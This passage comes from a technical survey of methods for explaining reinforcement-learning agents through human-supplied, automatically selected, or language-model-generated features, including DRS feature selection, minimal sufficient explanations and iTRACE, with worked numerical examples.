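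If the model is right 95% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best predictor based on the features is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67. Users who get a low score can label more features and try again. The score does not measure how much is missing, though. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of its true-or-false inputs are true. If the list leaves out a single input, the remaining inputs predict no better than guessing, and the score drops from 1 to 0.

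### How sure the system can be

Sreedharan and colleagues calculate a probability that each predicate really is a precondition. A precondition is always true when the action works. They assume that an unrelated predicate is true in those states as often as it is anywhere else. After the system sees the predicate in one state where the action works, its probability of being a precondition rises from p to

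$$\frac{p}{p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where f is the share of all states in which the predicate is true. Suppose p starts at 0.5. For a predicate that is true in 20% of states, one such observation raises the probability to 0.83 and a second raises it to 0.96. For a predicate that is true in 99% of states, ten observations raise it only to about 0.53, because the system would probably have seen the predicate every time anyway.

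The same calculation also works when detectors make mistakes. When a detector reports a predicate absent, the system lowers that predicate's probability by an amount that depends on the detector's error rates, rather than eliminating it immediately. It drops the predicate only when the probability falls below a cutoff, which was 0.01 in the experiments. For example, suppose the detector for the predicate that is true in 20% of states is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. One report of absence lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.012, just above the cutoff, so a single error does not eliminate the right predicate, though a second report of absence would.

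The researchers checked their assumption about unrelated predicates in Sokoban. The share of states in which such a predicate was true differed by at most 0.018 between states where an action worked and states in general. To simplify the experiments, they also assumed that the predicates were independent. They did not test this second assumption, because many of the predicates people supplied were plainly correlated, and some described the same thing. Sampling cannot distinguish two predicates that always occur together, however many samples are taken.

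### Lower bounds on cost

For a foil that works but costs too much, the system looks for predicates that make an action expensive. It defines the cost of an action given some predicates as its lowest cost in any state where they are all true. In another version of Sokoban, pushing a box costs 10 from a pink cell and 1 from anywhere else. Suppose the agent's plan costs 12, and the foil has five ordinary moves and a push from a pink cell. Given "wall on the left", the lowest cost of a push is 1, so the foil costs at least 6, which doesn't show that it is worse. Given "on a pink cell", the lowest cost is 10, so the foil costs at least 15, which is more than the agent's plan.

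The search begins with one predicate per step and allows more until the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan. If it runs out of predicates first, the system again reports that the list is incomplete. Because the system samples only some of the states, it may miss a low-cost one and report a bound that is too high.

### Results in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

The search found the right answer for every foil the researchers tried. The predicate counts in the table include each predicate's negation.

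| Test | Who supplied the predicates | Predicates | Average detector accuracy | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 1 (three foils) | the researchers | 20 | 99.72% (both levels) | about 0.5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 4 (one foil) | the researchers | 20 | 99.72% (both levels) | 0.86 |
| Sokoban, pushing costs more with the switch off | six students | 36 | 99.46% | 0.9996 |
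| Sokoban, pushing costs more from pink cells | seven students | 64 | 99.34% | 0.998 |

The low figures for level 1 come from very common predicates, such as "not on the rope". The system still chose correctly because it had eliminated all the alternatives after about 100 samples. But the person running the system is supposed to set a minimum probability for giving an explanation, and a minimum of 0.6 would have suppressed three correct answers out of four in this game.

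The Montezuma test is also favourable, since the researchers picked the foils and wrote predicates they thought relevant. In Sokoban, students who did not know the research played the game and then said what seemed to matter. They gave 25 different predicates for one version and 38 for the other, including the switch and the pink cells. This is better evidence that people can supply the right words, at least in a small game where the cause is a coloured cell.

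The students did only part of the work, however. The researchers merged duplicates, dropped a few predicates they couldn't understand, and wrote scripts to find examples for the detectors, with an average of around 200 positive examples per predicate. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that collecting everything from one person would be taxing, and suggest a shared database of common features for each kind of task. That would save effort, but the person asking would again have to use words somebody else chose.

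### Asking for a missing feature

When the list turns out to be incomplete, simply asking for more features might produce many irrelevant ones. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest instead showing the person a saliency map of the state in question and asking what in the highlighted area might matter. The system would then test each suggestion with the same search.

In an earlier proposal, a robot finds a missing feature by comparing plans. Gao, She and Chai (2017), in *Interactive Learning of State Representation through Natural Language Instruction and Explanation*, imagine a person teaching a robot to heat water by telling it to move a cup to the oven, turn the oven on and off, and move the cup back to the table. The robot has no predicate for temperature, so by its own records it could have reached the same result without the oven. It tells the person this and asks what the extra steps achieve.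 The person replies that the water gets hot, and the robot adds a predicate for high temperature. The paper describes work in progress and reports no test results.

The system also needs a detector for the new feature the user has named. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, including Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system built to obtain a detector with few questions. The researchers tested it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can craft a ladder from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no feature for being there.

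PRESCA asks the user how the new feature relates to one it already has, because few states are in the storage area and asking only about random states would waste the user's time. For example, the user might say that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. PRESCA then lets the agent act at random until it picks up a broken ladder, and treats the state just before that as a likely example of being in the storage area. It asks the user about states near such examples, which are probably also in the storage area, and about random states, which probably are not.

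After 303 answers, PRESCA had a detector it could use to train the agent. On all ten maps, the agent delivered the ladder and kept out of the storage area, while an agent with ordinary training went in every time. When the closest known feature was one or two causal steps further away, PRESCA needed about 380 answers and also had the user mark the relevant area in 15 or 30 pictures. The user in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. A real person would have to judge about 300 pictures to teach the system one predicate, although later users could reuse it.

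Language models can reduce this work. In *InterPreT*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024) let people correct a robot in ordinary sentences. If the robot proposes to pick up a coaster, the person might answer that the coaster is too large to grasp. The language model GPT-4 turns this into a predicate, "small enough for the gripper to grasp", and writes a short program to compute it from data about the detected objects. If the program later contradicts something the person says, GPT-4 revises it. With predicates learned from simple tasks, the robot completed 73% of the hardest new tasks in simulation and 40% in the real world. Han and colleagues used the predicates for planning, but many are preconditions, the kind of fact given in Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations.

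Some features are easier to demonstrate than to describe. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier method in which a person moves a robot from places where a feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to far from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that decreases along these paths.

Newer systems also ask about or revise features already on the list. The robot in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. The variation could mean that the person doesn't care about a feature or that they weren't paying attention to it, so the robot says which feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations. It can ask only about features on its list, so it cannot discover that one is missing.

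*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, in which a language model edits a robot's feature list after each correction. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Adding features is not always enough. In a simple navigation test where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an older system that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

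FLEX relies on the language model to judge whether the list already covers a correction, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues' search checks the list against what actions do. Broadening also takes the list beyond what the person said. For example, the person mentioned a laptop, and the model guessed that they care about electronics in general.

### Wrong words and missing words

People may supply features that fit what they already believe. Someone convinced that everything in a Montezuma level depends on the skull will list predicates about the skull, and the system's explanations can use only those predicates. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations built from a person's own features could easily reinforce their confirmation bias. The search gives some protection because it eliminates a skull predicate once the action works in a state where that predicate is false. The probabilities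 also show when a predicate survived only because it is almost always true. Neither safeguard helps if the person's favourite predicate happens to be true in the same states as the real cause.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar words are part of the problem. It gives the example of a unit in a neural network that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched the sentiment of texts reasonably well. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, while a new word would remind people that the network's concept may differ. This view is hard to reconcile with the case for the user's own vocabulary, which rests on people already knowing what the words mean.

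Hewitt and colleagues object mainly that people may have no word for what drives a machine's behaviour. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind it. If a player asked about such a move, a system could correctly report that the player's list of features was incomplete, but the player would have nothing to add. Hewitt and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as machines surpass people. They accept that existing words might be enough for a long description, but think it would be too cumbersome to use in conversation or combine with other ideas.

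Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and suggested that systems could teach people new features, as tutoring software does. There is some evidence that this can work. Hewitt and colleagues describe a study in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won world championship titles, so the result does not show that ordinary users could learn such ideas.

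New words need checking as well. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught language models new words for concepts such as flattery or incorrect answers, then had the models describe what the words meant. To test a description, they gave it to a model in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions passed even though they contained words that people would see as unrelated to the concept, so a description can have the right effect on a model and still mislead a person who reads it.

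## The case for selecting a small sufficient set automatically

People tend to supply more features than an explanation needs. In a study by Sreedharan and colleagues, students who played Sokoban gave 38 predicates for one version of the game, but the explanation depended on only one. An algorithm can shorten such a list, either for each decision separately or once for the whole policy.

Explaining a single decision can require far fewer features than explaining the whole policy. Suppose an agent's first decision depends only on whether it has the key, its next only on whether the door is open, and its last only on where the enemy is. Each decision can then be explained with a single feature, but the whole policy requires all three.

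### Minimal sufficient explanations

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) introduced the idea of a minimal sufficient explanation in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. They wanted software to justify its recommended actions to people who know nothing about expected rewards. One of their systems advised students at the University of Waterloo on which two electives to take next. It used the records of 14,000 past students to predict grades and received rewards when a student met degree requirements.

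The value of a recommendation is a sum of future rewards, and one can group this sum by the situations that earn them:

$$V = \lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each r is the reward for one kind of situation, such as having completed six courses by the final term. The λ beside it is the expected number of times the student reaches that situation. An explanation consists of some of these terms. Khan and colleagues call it *sufficient* if its terms are enough to establish that the recommended action is best, even if every situation left out earned the lowest possible reward. It is also *minimal* if no explanation with fewer terms would be sufficient. This sense of "sufficient" is narrower than the one used earlier for predicates, because a set of terms justifies the action only in the current state, while a sufficient condition leads to the same action in every state where it holds.

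For example, suppose the recommended courses give a student a 0.9 chance of meeting a requirement worth 100 and a 0.8 chance of meeting another worth 50. The recommendation is worth 90 + 40 = 130. If the next best pair of courses is worth 85, the 90 from the first requirement is sufficient to explain the choice, because it exceeds 85 even if the second requirement earns nothing. If the next best pair is worth 110, the explanation needs both the 90 and the 40.

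The explanations were usually short. In the course-advising task, 134 explanations needed one of the four terms and 48 needed two. A second system prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands, and explained its prompts to their caregivers. In 382 randomly generated states, none of its explanations needed more than 6 of the 19 terms. Explanations were longer when the decision was close. In course advising, the second-best choice was worth on average 46% as much as the recommended courses when one term was enough, compared with 81% when two were needed.

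A short proof is not always easy to read. When 37 students compared these explanations with ones written by human advisors, 65% found the advisors' easier to understand. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the advisors' use of terms specific to the subject, whereas their program filled in general templates. Many students also wanted advice based partly on their interests and career plans, but the model contained neither, so no explanation built from its terms could mention them. The method also assumes that the task's variables already have meaningful names, and the researchers had to rewrite the names themselves for the handwashing task.

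### Agents that predict their own features

This method needs a full model of the task, including the probability of every outcome, and its explanations can mention only things that earn rewards. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) removes both restrictions by building an agent that predicts features of its own future.

For each action, one neural network predicts how much of each feature the agent will accumulate if it takes that action and then follows its policy. A feature could be fuel use, time spent in a dangerous region, or change in altitude. The prediction has the same form as a Q-value, but adds up a feature f instead of the reward:

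$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{, take } a \text{, then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

A second network combines these predictions into the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The agent values actions only through these predictions, so it does use the features that appear in its explanations. The predictions could still be inaccurate, so Lin and colleagues compared them with what happened in simulated play and found small errors by the end of training.

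Training such an agent is circular because its predictions and its policy depend on each other. The researchers train both networks together and use slowly updated copies to keep the targets stable. They proved that a simpler version, which stores values in tables, converges to the best policy under certain conditions. They rely on experiments for the neural network version. These agents ended up playing as well as ordinary ones over ten training runs in Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task described earlier, and Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a rocket.

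To explain why the agent prefers action A to action B, the method splits the difference between their Q-values into one contribution per feature:

$$Q(s,A) - Q(s,B) = \sum_i w_i \left( F_i(s,A) - F_i(s,B) \right)$$

If the second network computes a weighted sum, w is the weights in that sum. Otherwise, the method finds w using integrated gradients, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. This technique moves gradually from the predictions for B to those for A and averages how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

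Suppose the network multiplies two predictions, which are 3 and 4 for A and 1 and 2 for B. A is worth 12 and B is worth 2. On the way from B to A, the second prediction averages 3, so each unit of the first adds 3 to the output on average. The first prediction rises by 2, so it contributes 6. The second also rises by 2, while the first averages 2, so the second contributes 4. The contributions add up to 10, the difference between the values of the two actions.

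An agent with many features produces many contributions, so the method then searches for a minimal sufficient explanation. It adds up the positive contributions, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds the total size of the negative ones. Suppose five features contribute +6, +3, +1, −2 and −3 to the preference for A. The negative contributions add up to −5, and +6 alone outweighs them, so the explanation needs only that feature. If the largest contribution were +5, it would only cancel the negatives, and the explanation would also need the +3.

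The shortened explanation leaves out the two features that favour B. Somebody deciding whether to trust the agent might want to know about them, since they are the drawbacks the agent accepts. The charts in the paper avoid this by showing all contributions and marking the sufficient ones, but they become harder to read as the number of features grows.

Lin and colleagues give examples in which these explanations exposed faults. In Cart Pole, an agent near the right edge of the track pushed the cart left, and the explanation was the cart's position. When they mirrored the state, the agent pushed left again, towards the nearby edge, and the explanation was the angle of the pole. They concluded that the agent had not learned how important the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

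Another agent played Tug of War, a strategy game in which players buy buildings that produce soldiers in two lanes. When a large attack came in the bottom lane, the agent bought a single cheap building there and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted it would do damage in the top lane later, so it was saving its money. The opponent it trained against had never beaten it with such an attack.

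People still chose the features. The Tug of War agent with 17 features won nearly all its games and was more stable than the one with 131. Lin and colleagues defend designing features by hand because many applications already have suitable ones and explanations without them must use pixels. They also note that a single feature equal to the reward would be enough to learn the Q-values but would explain nothing. An algorithm that selects features only for their effect on performance would choose it, so a person has to exclude such features from the candidates.

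### Measuring what a feature list confuses

Explanations of single decisions leave the agent free to use all its features. Raman and colleagues propose an algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), that chooses one list of features for a whole policy. DRS starts with an ordinary trained agent, a list of candidate true-or-false features, and a number k. It selects k of the candidates, and the researchers then train a new agent that can use only those features.

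The algorithm needs to know how serious it would be to confuse two states. The *Q-distance* between states s and s′ is the largest difference between their Q-values for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \left| Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \right|$$

The abstraction error of a feature list, written ε, is then the largest Q-distance between two states that the list fails to separate.

On the ring of four cells from the first section, where each step that begins in cell 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, the best policy has these Q-values with a discount factor of 0.9:

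| Action | In cell 1 or 3 | In cell 2 or 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Step left | 9.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Step right | 9.1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The even-number predicate groups only cells with identical Q-values, so its abstraction error is 0. The divisible-by-three predicate groups cell 1 with cells 2 and 4. Each of those is at a Q-distance of 1.9 from cell 1, so the predicate's abstraction error is 1.9.

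### A guarantee that is usually too weak

Raman and colleagues use a result by Abel and colleagues to limit how much reward an agent can lose by relying on a feature list. For every starting state,

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Abel and colleagues first show that the value of an action in an abstract state can differ from its value in the real state by up to ε/(1 − γ). Choosing an action means comparing two such values, which doubles the possible error. The agent might make a mistake of this size at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes multiplies the bound by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

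For the even-number predicate, the bound is 0, so the agent loses nothing. For divisibility by three, the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. An agent on the ring can never collect more than 10 in total, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

The real loss is small. With the worse predicate, the agent must take the same action in cells 1, 2 and 4, and the best it can do is always step right, though stepping left does equally well. If it starts in cell 1, it leaves when it should have stayed and collects 9.1 instead of 10. If it starts in cell 4, it passes through cell 1 and makes the same mistake one step later, losing 0.81. Starting in cell 2 or 3, it loses nothing. The largest loss is therefore 0.9, and the average reward over the four starting cells is 9.07, which agrees with the 9.1 that Raman and colleagues report. The agent makes its mistake at most once, while the bound allows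 for one at every step.

Abel and colleagues noted that their bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible total reward, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when ε is less than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.005 for a factor of 0.99. Raman and colleagues say a tighter bound would be hard to obtain. In practice, the current guarantee is useful only for feature lists that capture almost every distinction that matters.

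### The optimisation program

DRS selects features by solving an optimisation problem. In the formulas below, xⱼ is 1 if the algorithm selects feature j, and Y is 1 if it counts a pair of states as separated. K is the number of candidate features, and cⱼ(s) is 1 if feature j is true in state s and 0 otherwise.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}) && (1)\\
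\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j \le k && (2)\\
& Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left| c_j(s) - c_j(s') \right| x_j && (3)\\
& Y_{s,s'} \le Y_{t,t'} \quad \text{whenever } D_{s,s'} < D_{t,t'} && (4)\\
& \sum_{s,s'} \mathbf{1}[\pi(s) \ne \pi(s')]\,Y_{s,s'} \ge \rho \sum_{s,s'} \mathbf{1}[\pi(s) \ne \pi(s')] && (5)\\
& x_j \in \{0,1\}, \quad Y_{s,s'} \in \{0,1\} && (6)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words:

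1. Make the total Q-distance between unseparated states as small as possible.
2. Select at most k features.
3. Count two states as separated only if they differ on at least one selected feature.
4. Count two states as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance is separated too.
5. Separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions.
6. Select each feature completely or not at all, and treat each pair of states in the same way.

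On the ring with k = 1, the even-number predicate separates every pair of cells with different Q-values, so the total is 0. Divisibility by three does not separate cell 1 from cells 2 and 4, so its total is 3.8 if each pair counts once. It also separates only two of the four pairs whose best actions differ, so it would fail the fifth line if ρ were 0.75.

The fourth line connects the total to the abstraction error, which depends only on the worst pair. Suppose one list fails to separate a single pair of states with a Q-distance of 10, while another fails to separate six pairs with Q-distances of 2 each. The totals are 10 and 12, so without the fourth line the algorithm would choose the first list, although its abstraction error is five times larger. With the line, the first list's total also includes the six less important pairs, even though the list separates them, because it fails to separate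 a more important one. This raises its total to 22, so the algorithm chooses the second list.

Raman and colleagues prove that, if ρ is 0, the solution has the smallest abstraction error of any list with k features. They also prove that, if no Q-value is off by more than δ, the abstraction error of the chosen list is at most 4δ above the minimum.

The user chooses the length of the list, k, and the algorithm finds a good list of that length. The list may be incomplete if k is too small and contain unnecessary features if k is too large, so finding a minimal complete list requires trying different values of k and checking each result.

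### Why selection is hard

There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 57 of the 228 candidates, so trying every list is impossible. Raman and colleagues prove that finding the list with the highest reward is NP-hard, even with perfect detectors and known Q-values, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing k sets that together cover items with the greatest total weight. For each item, the researchers construct two states that require opposite actions. For each set, they construct a feature that separates the two states of every item in that set. An agent always earns an item's weight if it can tell the item's two states apart, and earns half the weight on average if it can't. The best k features therefore correspond to the best k sets, so a fast method for choosing the best features would also solve the covering problem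 quickly.

Practical cases are easier because an agent encounters relatively few combinations of feature values. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the researchers found 1,951 combinations of values for the 228 candidate features. They treat all states with the same combination as one, and the selection then takes less than ten minutes.

This shortcut also means that the algorithm ignores the Q-distance between two states that agree on every candidate feature, however large that distance is. A total of zero therefore means that the selected features do as well as the whole candidate list on the recorded states, but the agent may still respond to something that isn't on the list.

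### Features that detectors sometimes get wrong

If detectors make mistakes, two states that differ on a feature may still look the same to the agent. Raman and colleagues also propose DRS-log, a version that takes this into account. Suppose a detector is right with probability δ in each state, independently of its other errors. Its readings for two states that truly differ will also differ if both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

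$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

A detector with 95% accuracy separates two states that differ in its feature with probability 0.905. With 85% accuracy, the probability is 0.745, so the detector fails to separate the states about a quarter of the time. If the states differ in two features detected with 85% accuracy, the chance that both detectors fail is 0.255², or about 0.065.

With perfect detectors, the second feature would not be needed to separate these states. DRS-log counts it as a backup by multiplying the selected features' failure probabilities, computed as a sum of logarithms. A feature list that is minimal for perfect detectors can therefore be too short for real ones.

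Automatic selection works only if the detectors' errors are independent. Raman and colleagues show that no selection method can protect against errors in the worst possible places. Even if each detector is wrong in just one state, that state may be the same for all of them, and the errors may make it look identical to the state it most needs to be distinguished from.

### Tests in five environments

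The researchers tested selection on CartPole, MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and Glucose, a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They ran each experiment with six random seeds and kept a quarter of the candidates, which meant 3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong.

Three simpler methods served as baselines for DRS. One selected features at random. Another gave priority to features that varied the most, meaning those that were true in about half of the states. The third, a greedy method, gave priority to features for which Q-values varied little among the states where the feature was true, and little among those where it was false. The table shows how much more reward DRS earned than the best of the three.

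| Environment | Perfect detectors | Imperfect detectors, after simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | did poorly | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

In MiniGrid, DRS kept an average of three of the four features for the direction the agent was facing, while the variance and greedy methods selected none of them. Keeping them makes sense because the agent moves in the direction it faces. DRS also did well there with Q-values from an agent trained for only 100,000 steps, so it may not need a perfect agent.

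Some of the large percentages come from low scores. In CartPole, agents could score at most 38 out of 100 with two features, and at most 43 with detectors that were 85% accurate. With three features and 95% accuracy, they reached 77.

Oddly, DRS did poorly in Pong with perfect detectors, but Raman and colleagues report that it was optimal with imperfect ones. They suggest that the selected features made better use of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the imperfect detectors output unrounded scores instead of true or false. A score for "ball above the middle" could also indicate roughly how far above the middle the ball is, which the feature's name does not convey.

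A possible advantage of agents built on features is that a person can correct a feature value when a detector gets it wrong. The last column of the table reports a test of this, although no people took part. The researchers made a random half of the detectors perfectly accurate, after first weakening the detectors and policies in every environment except CartPole by training them for less time. DRS had the highest reward after the corrections, but it also had the highest before them. In CartPole, the corrections raised DRS's reward by only 7%, so they do not explain most of its 40% lead.

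Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem that lists with a smaller abstraction error keep their advantage however many features a person corrects. The theorem already assumes most of this conclusion, because its premises are that a smaller abstraction error leads to a higher reward when all detectors are perfect, and that the ranking of lists stays the same as accuracy changes.

### The algorithm in the theorem and the one in the tests

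These experiments used a different version of DRS from the one proved optimal. The researchers left out the fourth line of the program, which they considered too strict, and set ρ to 0.75 instead of 0. If the program had no solution, they lowered ρ in steps of 0.05 until it did. Without the fourth line, the algorithm can choose a list that fails to separate one very important pair of states in exchange for separating many less important ones.

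They made the change for a practical reason. With perfect detectors in CartPole, the agent played worse when they put the line back, and also when they set ρ to 0. Minimising abstraction error exactly gave worse results than a compromise, which counts against using it as a guide to performance. This may be because, as in the ring of cells, the worst pair of states is one that the agent has to tell apart rarely or only once. The experiments are still evidence that DRS chooses useful features, because of the scores rather than the theorem.

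Another experiment tested whether automatic selection could replace human choice, using bird photographs labelled with 312 features. Earlier work usually keeps 112 of them, chosen by hand. With k = 112, DRS chose the same features, and with 80 features its accuracy was within 0.6% of the manual list's. But ranking features by how much they vary also picked the same 112, so the result supports automatic selection in general but gives no reason to prefer DRS to a much simpler method. Recognising birds also involves no sequence of decisions, so the test leaves out the long-term consequences that Q-distances are supposed to capture.

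The researchers also did much of the work themselves, choosing which quantities to measure and where to put the thresholds that turned them into predicates. For CartPole's four quantities, they set two thresholds each for position and angle and four each for the two velocities, which makes 12 candidates. In Glucose, they set the thresholds for each quantity by hand. If the clinically important blood-sugar level falls between two of these thresholds, DRS can't add one there. Language models can also write candidate lists, but DRS would still be limited to their suggestions.

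### Counting features in learned rules

DRS chooses features before the new agent trains. Another approach is to describe an existing agent with rules and see which features the rules use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples. A user defines the predicates, and a program searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the agent's recorded states and actions.

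The *feature coverage* of a predicate is its share of all the conditions in the rules:

$$\text{feature coverage} = \frac{\text{number of conditions that use the feature}}{\text{number of conditions in all the rules}}$$

Suppose the program has learned four rules for a warehouse robot:

- Move forward if you are carrying nothing and there is a shelf for delivery to the north.
- Move forward if you are carrying a shelf for delivery and there is another robot to the east.
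- Turn right if you are carrying a shelf for delivery and the goal is to the east.
- Load if you are carrying nothing and there is a shelf for delivery to the south.

Four of the eight conditions in the rules concern what the robot is carrying, which gives that feature a coverage of 50%. The location of shelves has 25%, and the other robot and the goal have 12.5% each.

Veronese and colleagues tracked these shares while two agents learned to work together in a simulated warehouse. The share for shelves rose during training, and the share for the goal fell from 25% to 20%. Coverage can also differ by action, and the location of shelves mattered much more for loading than it did on average. In another task, where a car had to cross an intersection, the rules mostly used the distance to other vehicles and whether those vehicles were crossing, and hardly used the predicates for vehicles directly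 in front or in the same lane.

Feature coverage is easy to compute and doesn't require Q-values, but it counts how often a feature appears in the rules, not how often it affects a decision. A rule that applies once in a thousand steps counts as much as an equally long rule that applies constantly. Because the search favors short rules, it may also use only one of two predicates that would work equally well, leaving the other with a coverage of zero even if it is the one the agent responds to.

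The researchers also randomly changed the values of one predicate in the rules, such as replacing "carrying a shelf for delivery" with "carrying the wrong shelf", and measured the *activation rate*, which is how often the rules prescribe the action the agent took. In the warehouse, changing the predicates for the robot's load or for the shelves lowered this rate the most, and changing the predicate for the other robot had the least effect. Veronese and colleagues suggest that users who want a shorter feature list could probably drop the predicate for the other robot.

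That would be risky, because even the unchanged rules had an activation rate of just under 30% at best. They did not account for most of what the agents did, and the other robot's position could matter in those cases, for instance when one robot has to wait for the other to pass. In a second game, where two agents guard a target from a third, changing any single predicate made little difference. The researchers conclude that all the features are equally important there, but the same result could occur if the predicates overlap so much that no single one is necessary.

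## The case for features found by language models or inside the agent's network

In the methods described so far, people supplied the features, the candidates to select from, or at least the corrections from which a language model derived new features. One way to avoid this work is to have a language model list the features and write the code that computes them. Another is to look for features inside the trained agent's network and name them afterwards.

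### A feature list written by a vision-language model

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, a system for agents that see their environment as images. It uses vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures, and works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the environment and some example frames, and lists the features that matter for the agent's next action. The researchers repeat the query 50 times and keep the most common answer.
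2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a program that computes these features from a frame, again in 50 attempts.
3. A small neural network learns to imitate the chosen program.
4. A decision tree learns to choose actions from the network's output.

The researchers tested iTRACE in three environments, for which GPT-4o produced these lists:

| Environment | Task | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Skiing | Steer downhill through gates | Horizontal positions of the next gate's two poles, the gate's height on the screen, position of the closest tree (across and down), the skier's horizontal position and speed |
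| BabyAI | Find a red ball in a grid of cells | The ball's position (across and up), whether it is visible, whether something blocks the way ahead, to the left or to the right |
| Highway | Drive fast without crashing | The car's position (across and down) and speed, whether there is a lane above and below, position and speed of the vehicle ahead and of one vehicle in each neighbouring lane |

GPT-4o also marks the features that require more than one frame, such as the skier's speed.

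In iTRACE, a program called Segment Anything cuts each frame into regions and records their size, colour and position. A vision-language model labels the regions in a few example frames, then writes rules that use these properties to recognise objects such as the skier in new frames. The vision-language model does not read positions directly from the picture, because such models make spatial mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe a picture tile by tile, its description put one tree just above another but gave a location two columns to the side.

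Many of the generated programs were useless, so the researchers discarded those that crashed or gave the same output for every test image. They then grouped programs with identical outputs and took one from the largest group. In Skiing, the largest group contained 72% of the 50 programs. In BabyAI and Highway, it contained only two programs (4%), because most of the others had returned constant values. The researchers attribute the low agreement mainly to different ways of scaling distances. Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that they are correct, since the same model wrote both and could have made the same mistake twice.

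The chosen program is too slow for training an agent. It took 76 seconds to process 32 Skiing frames, while the network that imitates it took 0.004 seconds. On 1,000 test frames per environment, the network matched the program on 94.8% to 100% of its yes-or-no values. The mean squared error was below 0.005 for most numerical features, but 1.153 for one Highway feature. Judging by the order of the feature list, that feature is the position of the vehicle directly ahead, which is nearly essential for driving.

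These figures measure how well the network copies the program, so a network that repeated all of the program's mistakes would get a perfect score. The model mislabelled some regions, marking the skier as decoration in one example frame and decorations as parts of the skier in another. The researchers argue that the programs still work as long as some labels are correct, but they did not compare the programs' output with human labels.

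### The tree and its performance

Each branching point in iTRACE's decision tree compares one feature x with a threshold:

$$y = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w x - b)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 10, w = 1 and b = 0.5, a feature value of 0.6 gives y ≈ 0.73. Because y changes gradually with the feature value, it can be used during training to determine which way to move the threshold. During play, the agent takes one branch if the number in brackets is positive and the other if it is not. At the end of a branch, weighted sums of a few features determine the probability of each action, so a reader has to follow some arithmetic as well as a series of tests.

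The reader also needs to know how some features are encoded. When the red ball is out of sight, the BabyAI detector sets its horizontal position to 0 and its height to −5. A rule that tests for a height below −4 would therefore mean "the ball is not visible", though it appears to describe a location.

In all three environments, the tree played better than an ordinary neural network given the same features, and almost as well as a black-box network that learned from the frames. The researchers did not test whether people understand the trees. They treated good performance as an indirect sign that the features are meaningful, but an agent can also play well with a feature that consistently measures something other than its name suggests.

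### What people still contribute to iTRACE

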